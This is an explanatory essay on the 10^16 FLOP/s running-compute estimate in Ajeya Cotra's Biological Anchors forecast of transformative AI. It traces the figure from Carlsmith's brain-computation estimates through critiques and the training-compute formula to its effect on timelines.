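# The computation needed to run a transformative AI model: the 10^16 FLOP/s estimate in the Biological Anchors report

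## What the number measures and the brain estimate it starts from

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to estimate when an AI developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI (TAI) model. One input to her forecast is how much computation such a model performs while running. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts this at about 10^16 arithmetic operations per second at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The brain estimate draws on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

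### Units and definitions

The estimate is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, written FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Estimates in this field can differ by factors of thousands or millions, so writers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

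Running compute is what a finished model uses as it works. Training compute is the total used to produce the model, and it is usually far larger. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A transformative model is a single AI model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* says that Cotra more exactly means AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

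The same model can run quickly or slowly depending on the hardware, so Cotra measures running compute in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. A 2022 guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI quotes her example. A person reads about 3–4 words of non-technical text per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process 3–4 words. If a model runs at 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s and processes 3,000–4,000 words per second, each second on the clock contains 1,000 subjective seconds. In each of those, the model performs as many FLOP as a brain does in one second. If the brain figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware performs 10^18 FLOP/s, but the running compute is still 10^15 FLOP per subjective second.

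The rest of the forecast depends on this quantity. Cotra uses running compute to set the model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The size determines how much data training needs, and therefore how much compute. Cotra then uses trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending to estimate the year when a developer could afford that much compute.

### Carlsmith's question

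Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. The computer does not have to work the way a brain does or be conscious.

That is different from asking how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to, or what the smallest sufficient number is. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), illustrates the differences with a bridge-building analogy. A builder wants to know whether a pile of bricks is big enough to bridge a river, and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, there is no clear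 answer to how many bricks it "equals", but the builder can still ask how many bricks would do the same job.

Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data quickly enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even with enough FLOP/s, the computer would need the right software to do what a person does, and that software may be very hard to create.

Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them in neuroscience. They disagreed, and Carlsmith warns that those interviewed may have leaned towards lower numbers.

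### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance.

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's axon to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the chemistry.

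The calculation starts from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14–10^15 synapses. It then multiplies this by how often a spike arrives at each synapse. The research project AI Impacts gives a best guess of 0.1–2 times per second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1–1. These estimates are low mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed rates of 10 or even 100 per second, which partly explains why they came out higher.

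The last factor is the number of FLOP per spike. If a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, one FLOP covers it. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to leave room for complications. One earlier estimate, for instance, budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's response unfolds over 20 milliseconds. Altogether:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

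Divided among 10^11 neurons, this range comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The top end would be enough to simulate each neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses equations for the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

The estimate also has to cover learning. Carlsmith is less sure about this part, though many of the processes involved are slow and so may need little computation per second. He doubts that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

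The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14–10^15 synapses need 10^17–10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. There are also arguments for a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful, and evolution worked under limits on volume and energy that engineers do not share. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is sufficient than that it is necessary.

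### The other three methods

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, estimates how much computation that job takes, and scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations per second. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13–10^14 FLOP/s. The multiplier from the retina to the whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20, which is too wide to be of much help.

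For the visual cortex, Carlsmith began with an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate. He then guessed how much more computation it would need to match human vision and what share of the brain does comparable work. His middle case assumes 100 times more computation and a share of 0.01–0.1%, which gives 10^15–10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up".

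The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper bound on its computation. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10^21 operations per second if each erased a single bit. The bound is not strict, because the brain need not work through operations that resemble FLOP.

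The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain looked no better at this than a V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got a much higher figure. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
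|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional: retina | Edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional: retina | Neural networks that predict retinal output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | Image classifiers | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Limit | Landauer's principle at 20 watts | At most 7×10^21, or about 10^21 for 8-bit operations |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
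| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed, a figure a million times higher. These probabilities are his personal degrees of belief. His median estimate for one particular type of brain model is also around 10^15 FLOP/s.

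### The case for a much higher figure

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. The estimate matters to their argument because it implies that human-level AI would be very expensive to run.

The gap comes from how much computation each estimate assigns to a neuron. Christiano, replying to the essay online, read it as assuming 1–10 million FLOP each time a synapse fires, while Carlsmith assumes 1–100 FLOP. Part of the support for the higher figure was the computation needed to train a model to imitate a neuron fairly precisely. Carlsmith had already listed similar evidence among the reasons his range might be too low. Beniaguev and colleagues built a neural network in 2020 to mimic a single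 neuron, and its size could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Christiano, who had also advised on both Open Philanthropy reports, thought the figure was hard to reconcile with what AI could already do. If it fairly indicated how much computation a task needs, matching the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used. Yet machines already matched people on a range of measurable perceptual tasks. He added that robots walked and grasped objects using networks of only hundreds of thousands of artificial neurons, which by the essay's accounting should have performed worse than a nematode worm. He also argued that, by the same accounting, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 should behave like a brain of about 1,000 neurons. He later withdrew the GPT-3 comparison as unfair but kept the one about vision.

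Christiano also objected that if each synapse performed millions of operations, the brain would be doing an enormous amount of local computation with very little communication between its parts. He knew of very few human-designed computations like that. Synapses contain a great deal of molecular machinery, but they do many things besides compute.

Christiano also checked the energy required. A 16-bit FLOP erases at least 16 bits, so 10^20 FLOP/s means at least 1.6×10^21 erasures per second. At the physical minimum of 3×10^-21 joules each, that takes about 5 watts. He called this nearly half of the brain's power, but it is a quarter of the 20 watts that Carlsmith uses. At 10^21 FLOP/s the minimum is 48 watts, more than the brain uses. This makes the high figure look implausible but doesn't rule it out, because the brain doesn't have to erase bits the way a digital chip does.

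Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they did not believe that a machine must simulate neurons precisely to be as useful as a brain. Christiano replied that, in that case, he could not see where their numbers came from. The two sides are partly discussing different quantities. Success in machine vision is evidence about how much computation is *sufficient* for a task, and the brain could be using far more than that. Cotra's forecast depends on the sufficient amount, so Christiano's examples are more relevant to it than the complexity of a neuron is. But they are only examples, and as Carlsmith points out, the visual cortex does much more than classify images.

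### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses 86 billion neurons, 10^14–10^15 synapses and a mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second. Multiplying the synapse count by the firing rate gives 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 synaptic operations per second, which is within Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses.

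*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.24×10^18 by a second method that starts from storage capacity. The first range is based on a firing rate of 1,000–2,000 cycles per second, the maximum that a neuron's recovery time allows. At 0.7 cycles per second, the same formula gives roughly 6×10^13 to 6×10^14 FLOP/s. The brain's energy use seems to rule out an average rate near the maximum, so the paper is weak evidence for a figure above 10^15.

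Research on brain emulation has a stricter aim than Carlsmith's, because an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. The computation this requires depends heavily on the level of detail needed. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s for a simple network model to 10^43 FLOP/s for tracking single molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still describes the necessary level of detail as unresolved. It also reports that the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal-sized brains are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that neither is a constraint.

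*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its central value for the brain, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s is instead an estimate for an AI model, which she reached by multiplying a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by ten.

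## From the brain estimate to 10^16: the factor of ten and the range around it

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for matching everything a brain does. Cotra needed an estimate for something narrower, a neural network that people could design and train with the methods of 2020. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she said she made two adjustments, one raising the estimate and the other lowering it.

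Cotra lowers the figure because a transformative model may not need all of a brain's abilities. She starts from a "virtual human", a program that can do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thinks such a program would be somewhat more than enough to transform the economy, since a transformative model could be better than people at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere. If human designs were as good as evolution's, she would therefore lower the estimate by about one order of magnitude.

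She raises the figure because human designs are usually worse than evolution's, by "a couple of orders of magnitude". Evolution had billions of years to work on eyes and other organs, while a tiny fraction of humanity has spent about a hundred years improving cameras. She expected the neural networks of 2020 to lag behind the brain in a similar way. Together:

10^15 (brain) × 1/10 (less capability needed) × 100 (less efficient design) = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second

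The factor of ten therefore comes from two rough guesses that partly cancel. If human designs lag by one order of magnitude instead of two, the estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, and if they lag by three, it is 10^17.

### Devices and their natural counterparts

Cotra judged the efficiency of human designs using Christiano's rough comparisons between manufactured devices and the organs or organisms that do the same job.

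A dialysis machine, for example, draws 2–3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of around 170 watts. Christiano did not know how much power kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of body mass. On those numbers, the machine uses over 300 times as much energy as the kidneys.

Solar panels convert sunlight somewhat more efficiently than leaves, but they take far more energy to make. Christiano converted their price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and found that a panel takes about 4,000 days to generate that much. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so the panel is roughly 10,000 times slower.

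| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Running energy | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Running energy | 1–2 worse |
| Machines that move | Animals | Running energy | 2 worse |
| V100 graphics processor | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 graphics processor | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
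| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Solar panel | Plants | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Plants | Time to repay the energy cost | 4 worse |
| Fuel made from electricity | Fat made by the liver | Time to repay the energy cost | 2 worse |

In Christiano's summary, human artifacts typically need 2–3 orders of magnitude more energy or mass than biological systems for the same performance, and manufacturing costs add a further 2–4. The energy used to run an artifact is the closest of these measures to the compute used to run a model, and its gaps are among the smaller ones, at 1–3 orders of magnitude.

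The individual figures are rough. For energy storage, Christiano's own calculation gives about 20,000 hours for the industrial process and 12 for the liver, a gap of more than three orders of magnitude, but his table lists it as two. The solar comparison depends on which stage of photosynthesis is measured. Photosynthetic cells can turn up to 28% of the energy in sunlight into the fuel that cells use directly, but only about 9% into sugar and 3–6% into harvestable energy. A 20% efficient panel is therefore worse than photosynthesis by the first measure and better by the other two.

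The choice of devices may also make the gaps look too small. Christiano noted that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless as a prosthetic, so nobody invests in building it. He wanted a more representative sample but was not sure what that would mean. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* was intended to be broader, but its project page lists no results yet.

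### AI systems and animals

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* describes her comparison of a honeybee with AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft. She found the two about equally impressive. Taken at face value, this means AlphaStar uses computation about as efficiently as a honeybee's brain, which would make the adjustment smaller than the two or three orders of magnitude suggested by the devices.

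Alexander was baffled by the comparison between AlphaStar and a bee. He asked "Impressive at what?", since the two do different things and there is no common scale for comparing them.

Giving a bee and a program the same task helps only partly. A bee's visual system can recognise many kinds of things, and probably only a small part of it handles the task in any one experiment. Counting the whole system includes abilities that the experiment doesn't use, which makes evolution look less efficient than it is. If bees had to perform only that one task to survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons.

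Cotra also used animals to check her training estimates. If a transformative model needed ten orders of magnitude more training compute than she thought, AI in 2020 should have been far short of the abilities of a fruit fly, whose brain is about 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, AI should already have matched primates or large birds. She called this examination "cursory" and concluded that an error of several orders of magnitude was fairly unlikely, but the check is too coarse to distinguish a factor of ten from a factor of one or a hundred.

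### Judgment and the size of the range

In her report, Cotra describes the factor of ten as a "relatively modest constant factor" that reflects qualitative considerations about how sophisticated neural networks seemed in 2020. No formula derives it from these comparisons. Alexander pointed out that the device comparisons span five orders of magnitude, from one order better than nature to four orders worse. He still thought they made the method "less mystical", because nature's version is usually better by a finite and fairly modest amount, which a forecaster can add to the error bars.

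Cotra told Filan that the brain estimate alone is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that comparing a brain to a transformative model adds a lot more uncertainty. She represents the uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten.

David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026), gives Cotra's estimate of the design gap as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. If the brain figure is uncertain by two orders either way, as in Carlsmith's range, and the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.2 orders either way. Around a centre of 10^16, this gives a range from roughly 6×10^13 to 2×10^18 FLOP/s.

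Even that range is probably too narrow, because it leaves out how far a transformative model could fall short of a brain. If the comparison between model and brain is uncertain by three orders of magnitude in either direction, the combined uncertainty rises to 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the range runs from about 2.5×10^12 to 4×10^19 FLOP/s. The model would need a small fraction of the brain's computation at the bottom of that range and tens of thousands of times as much at the top.

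The centre of the range also assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and Cotra expected designs to keep improving. Chess shows how much software can change the computation needed to run a program. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. He found that a team with the newer algorithms could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. The saving depends on the standard of play, because the old algorithms could not reach modern strength with any realistic amount of computation.

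### Whether devices are a guide to algorithms

Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the devices have little to do with machine learning in 2020. He argued that a kidney machine or a solar panel would have led to much the same estimate for the state of learning algorithms twenty years earlier or later. Alexander had not come across this point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

The claim about timing is a little too strong. Christiano's notes suggest that computer chips became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the V100, and that solar panels cost about 100 times more in the 1960s than when he was writing. So some of the gaps would have looked much wider a few decades ago. But these gains came from better manufacturing and physics, and they aren't evidence about whether learning algorithms had improved, so the main objection still holds.

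The V100 comparison has two problems, even though the V100 seems to be the most relevant device on the list. First, Christiano measured how many operations the chip performs per watt. A better chip would close the gap with the brain on that measure without changing the number of operations a model needs, which is what Cotra was estimating. Second, his calculation assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure he called aggressive, so the result is not independent evidence about how brains and machines compare.

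That leaves the general pattern that human and evolved solutions to the same problem are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other. This gives some reason to expect a transformative model to need computation in the same broad range as the brain's, but very little reason to prefer a factor of ten over a factor of one or a hundred.

### Evolution's other aims

Another objection is that evolution did not select brains for minimal computation. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on energy from food and learn enough during childhood, and its number of operations per second may be a by-product of those constraints.

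Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, answered this in an online discussion of the report. He said the same is true of the device comparisons. Evolution did not select flying animals only for their ratio of power to weight, but a comparison of animals with aircraft on that measure ignores the other traits it selected for. Any resulting loss in power-to-weight ratio is already part of the measured gap. To treat the brain as an exception, one would have to name a trait that evolution selected for and show that it clearly trades off against efficient computation.

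The person Shah was debating replied that the objection was about the balance between size and learning time. An engineer who wants to minimise training compute can trade a larger model against a longer training run, but evolution had no reason to strike the same balance. A brain 1,000 times smaller with ten times as much learning might work better. Shah's answer deals with the average device, but it does not settle whether the brain's balance between size and learning time is typical.

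Energy is one candidate for the property Shah asked for. A reader of Jennifer Lin's *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022) expected natural selection to put much more pressure on energy use than AI developers would, but saw no such difference for computation. But energy limits how often neurons in a brain fire, so pressure to save energy was also pressure to save the operations that Carlsmith counts.

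### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay criticizes Moravec, among others. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, based on an estimate of when computers would match the brain. According to Alexander, Moravec was almost exactly right about the growth of computing power, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra would answer that Moravec ignored the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more fundamental.

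Yudkowsky illustrated his point with electricity. The brain runs on 20 watts, but we can't infer that human-level AI will need the same amount, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argued that they will use computation just as differently, and that people fail to notice only because they understand neither process: "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He also suspected that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient. If AI developers could recover all of that factor of 100, running compute would fall to 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure.

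Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, discussed the 20-watt comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if there were no better measure and if power behaved as computation does, with AI improving steadily as it used more power and showing insect-like abilities at around an insect's consumption. He thought there was more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation than its use of power. If he is right, the energy gaps between devices and organs overstate the gap in software, which supports Cotra's choice of a fairly small factor.

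Karnofsky's broader defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the method puts bounds on the date of transformative AI. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build it in the way Cotra models. But he argues that once they can afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks, they can also afford any cheaper route that someone has found by then. On this reading, 10^16 FLOP/s only has to be large enough. The defence would fail if the true requirement were closer to the 10^20 FLOP/s or more that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders propose for the brain.

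The defence is weaker for 10^16 as a central estimate, as Cotra uses it. She recognised that routes needing less computation make her forecast too late, but thought that other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable training data, might roughly offset this.

Yudkowsky also answered the bounding argument. Such a bound assumes that the architecture works at all at the larger size, and he suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Lin raised a related possibility, that the brain relies on some "special sauce" outside the range of current algorithms, in which case no constant factor would make up the difference. A commenter on her review described the disagreement as one of priors, with Lin putting the chance at about 50% and Cotra at 10%. The commenter thought even 5% was generous.

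Events have so far supported Cotra and Karnofsky on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander observed that AI had kept improving predictably with computation and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared. He thought Cotra's forecast had predicted too late a date mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while she had assumed about 30%. However, the forecast is a poor test of the factor of ten. By the figures Alexander cites, effective training computation grew more than tenfold each year, so a tenfold error in the training requirement would move the predicted date by only about a year.

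## From running compute to model size and training compute

In Part 3 of her report, Cotra uses the 10^16 figure to estimate how many parameters a transformative model has, then uses that number to estimate how much training data it needs.

### The number of parameters

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In the simplest networks, each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so doubling the parameters doubles the FLOP. Other designs use each parameter more often, but the ratio of FLOP to parameters usually stays about the same as a given design grows. Cotra estimates that typical networks perform 1–100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass.

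She estimates that a model working at human speed needs 0.1–10 passes per second, for three reasons. A synapse in the brain receives a spike about 0.1–2 times per second, so if parameters are like synapses, a model should use each one about that often. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, so a language model that handles one token (a word or part of a word) per pass needs a few passes per second to keep up. Human reactions take about 250 milliseconds, or close to 100 milliseconds for fighter pilots and competitive video game players, so matching them takes 4–10 passes per second.

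(1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass) × (0.1 to 10 passes per second) = 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second

A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. The midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale is 10^15. Cotra expected researchers to aim for fewer parameters because that reduces the data they need, so she divided 10^16 by about 30 instead of 10, which gives a central estimate of 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

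The ratio is only a pattern among the networks of 2020. The chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters, while some language models use only a fraction of their parameters in each forward pass.

### The training formula

Cotra estimates training compute as:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| F | Running compute, in FLOP per subjective second | 10^16 |
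| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | 32 |
| P | Number of parameters | 3×10^14 |
| K and α | Constants that relate the amount of data to the number of parameters | 1,700 and 0.8 |

The effective horizon length is how much subjective time must pass before it is clear whether a small change made the model better or worse. It might be a single word for a model that predicts text, but much longer for one that gets feedback only at the end of a long project. Each data point covers one horizon, and training requires K × P^α data points. Because α is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

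With the values in the table, P^α is about 3.8×10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5×10^14 data points. At 32 seconds each, they add up to 2×10^16 subjective seconds, or about 660 million years. Multiplying the number of seconds by 10^16 FLOP per second gives a training requirement of about 2×10^32 FLOP.

Cotra gives median training requirements of about 10^31 FLOP for models with short horizons and 10^38 for those with long horizons, while Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 and 10^37. Rounding probably explains both differences. Her short, medium and long categories have median horizons about 1,000 times apart, so their training requirements should be about 1,000 times apart too. Medians of 3×10^31, 3×10^34 and 3×10^37 would fit that pattern, and either source could have rounded the first and last up or down to a power of ten.

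The worked example would still be about seven times too high. Its values for K and α come from a smaller example in Cotra's report, but her full model uses a range of values for each. The same constants also give a result roughly ten times too high for her estimate based on the human genome. This suggests the typical K in the full model is nearer 200 than 1,700.

### The horizon length

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and each tenfold increase in it requires ten times as much training compute.

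Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model probably has to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Ordinary training is much less efficient. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players practise for a few years. Developers might therefore have to train a model to be good at learning, and each trial would last as long as it takes to learn a skill. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over generations lasting months or years.

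Developers can also shorten the horizon. People can rate a model's actions immediately if they know which ones tend to work out well later, and a model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes, and its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

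Most tasks need a mixture of short-term and long-term skills, and small changes in the mixture have large effects on the effective horizon. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### How much of the forecast uses 10^16

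Cotra combined six estimates of training compute, which she called biological anchors. Three use the formula above with different horizons. She gave each anchor a probability and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Anchor | Basis | Uses 10^16 | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by a brain up to age 32 | No | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | Yes | 10^31 | 20% |
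| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | Yes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | Yes | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | Yes | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | No | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No | Not estimated | 10% |

The 10^16 figure therefore affects anchors that carry 75% of the total weight. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, the reverse of the weights in Part 3, but the sum is still 75%.

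The lifetime anchor uses the brain estimate directly. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI needs far more data than a person does. She then gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since nobody had trained a transformative model with them. That raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

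For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nematode-like nervous system performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the running compute at 10^16 but assumes only 7.5×10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The model would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter every second, far more than existing networks do. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly. She also estimated the cost of training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new video games as quickly as a person. If the genome anchor were right, the training would have cost less than $3 million, and she thought someone would probably have done it already. With a normal number of parameters, it would have cost about $200 million.

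Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast hardly changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He also thinks tests by the evaluation organisation METR rule out the shortest horizons, because they show that AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how soon feedback becomes informative during training. She also expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer tasks.

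### The effect of an error in running compute

In the three horizon anchors, an error in running compute affects training compute both directly and through the amount of data needed. If F is ten times lower, the model also has a tenth as many parameters, so it needs about 6.3 times less data. Training compute then falls by a factor of 10 × 6.3, or 63, which Cotra rounds to about two orders of magnitude.

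Under the genome anchor, the number of parameters is fixed, so training compute falls only tenfold. The lifetime anchor's estimate also falls tenfold if the brain estimate is ten times too high, but it stays the same if only Cotra's adjustment from brain to model is wrong.

The double effect also widens the uncertainty. If running compute is uncertain by 2.2 orders of magnitude in either direction, as calculated earlier, training compute is uncertain by about four. The full range of eight orders of magnitude is almost as wide as the nine between a horizon of one second and one of 32 years. So running compute could matter nearly as much as the horizon, which was Cotra's biggest worry.

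At the low end, the horizon anchors begin to overlap with the lifetime anchor. Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a model needed only 10^11–10^12 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of 1–10 seconds. She considered such a small model quite unlikely, because it would mean human designs were much more efficient than brains.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model later set their training requirements in the same way as Cotra, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes. Both models added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

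### What the error means in years

Converting an error in training compute into years requires the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives figures from John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data suggest 10.7-fold, with a factor of about 3.6 from more computation and about 3.0 from better algorithms.

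| Error in running compute | Error in training compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 63 times | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 4,000 times | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 250,000 times | 9.7 | 5.2 |

More recent figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Together, these rates would cover a 63-fold difference in 1.7–1.9 years. This check is rough because the companies also spend on compute for purposes other than training.

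### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander considers this about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed 30% a year, but the actual rate was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective computation she assumed and the actual 10.7-fold growth. Most of the rest comes from computation growing faster than she assumed.

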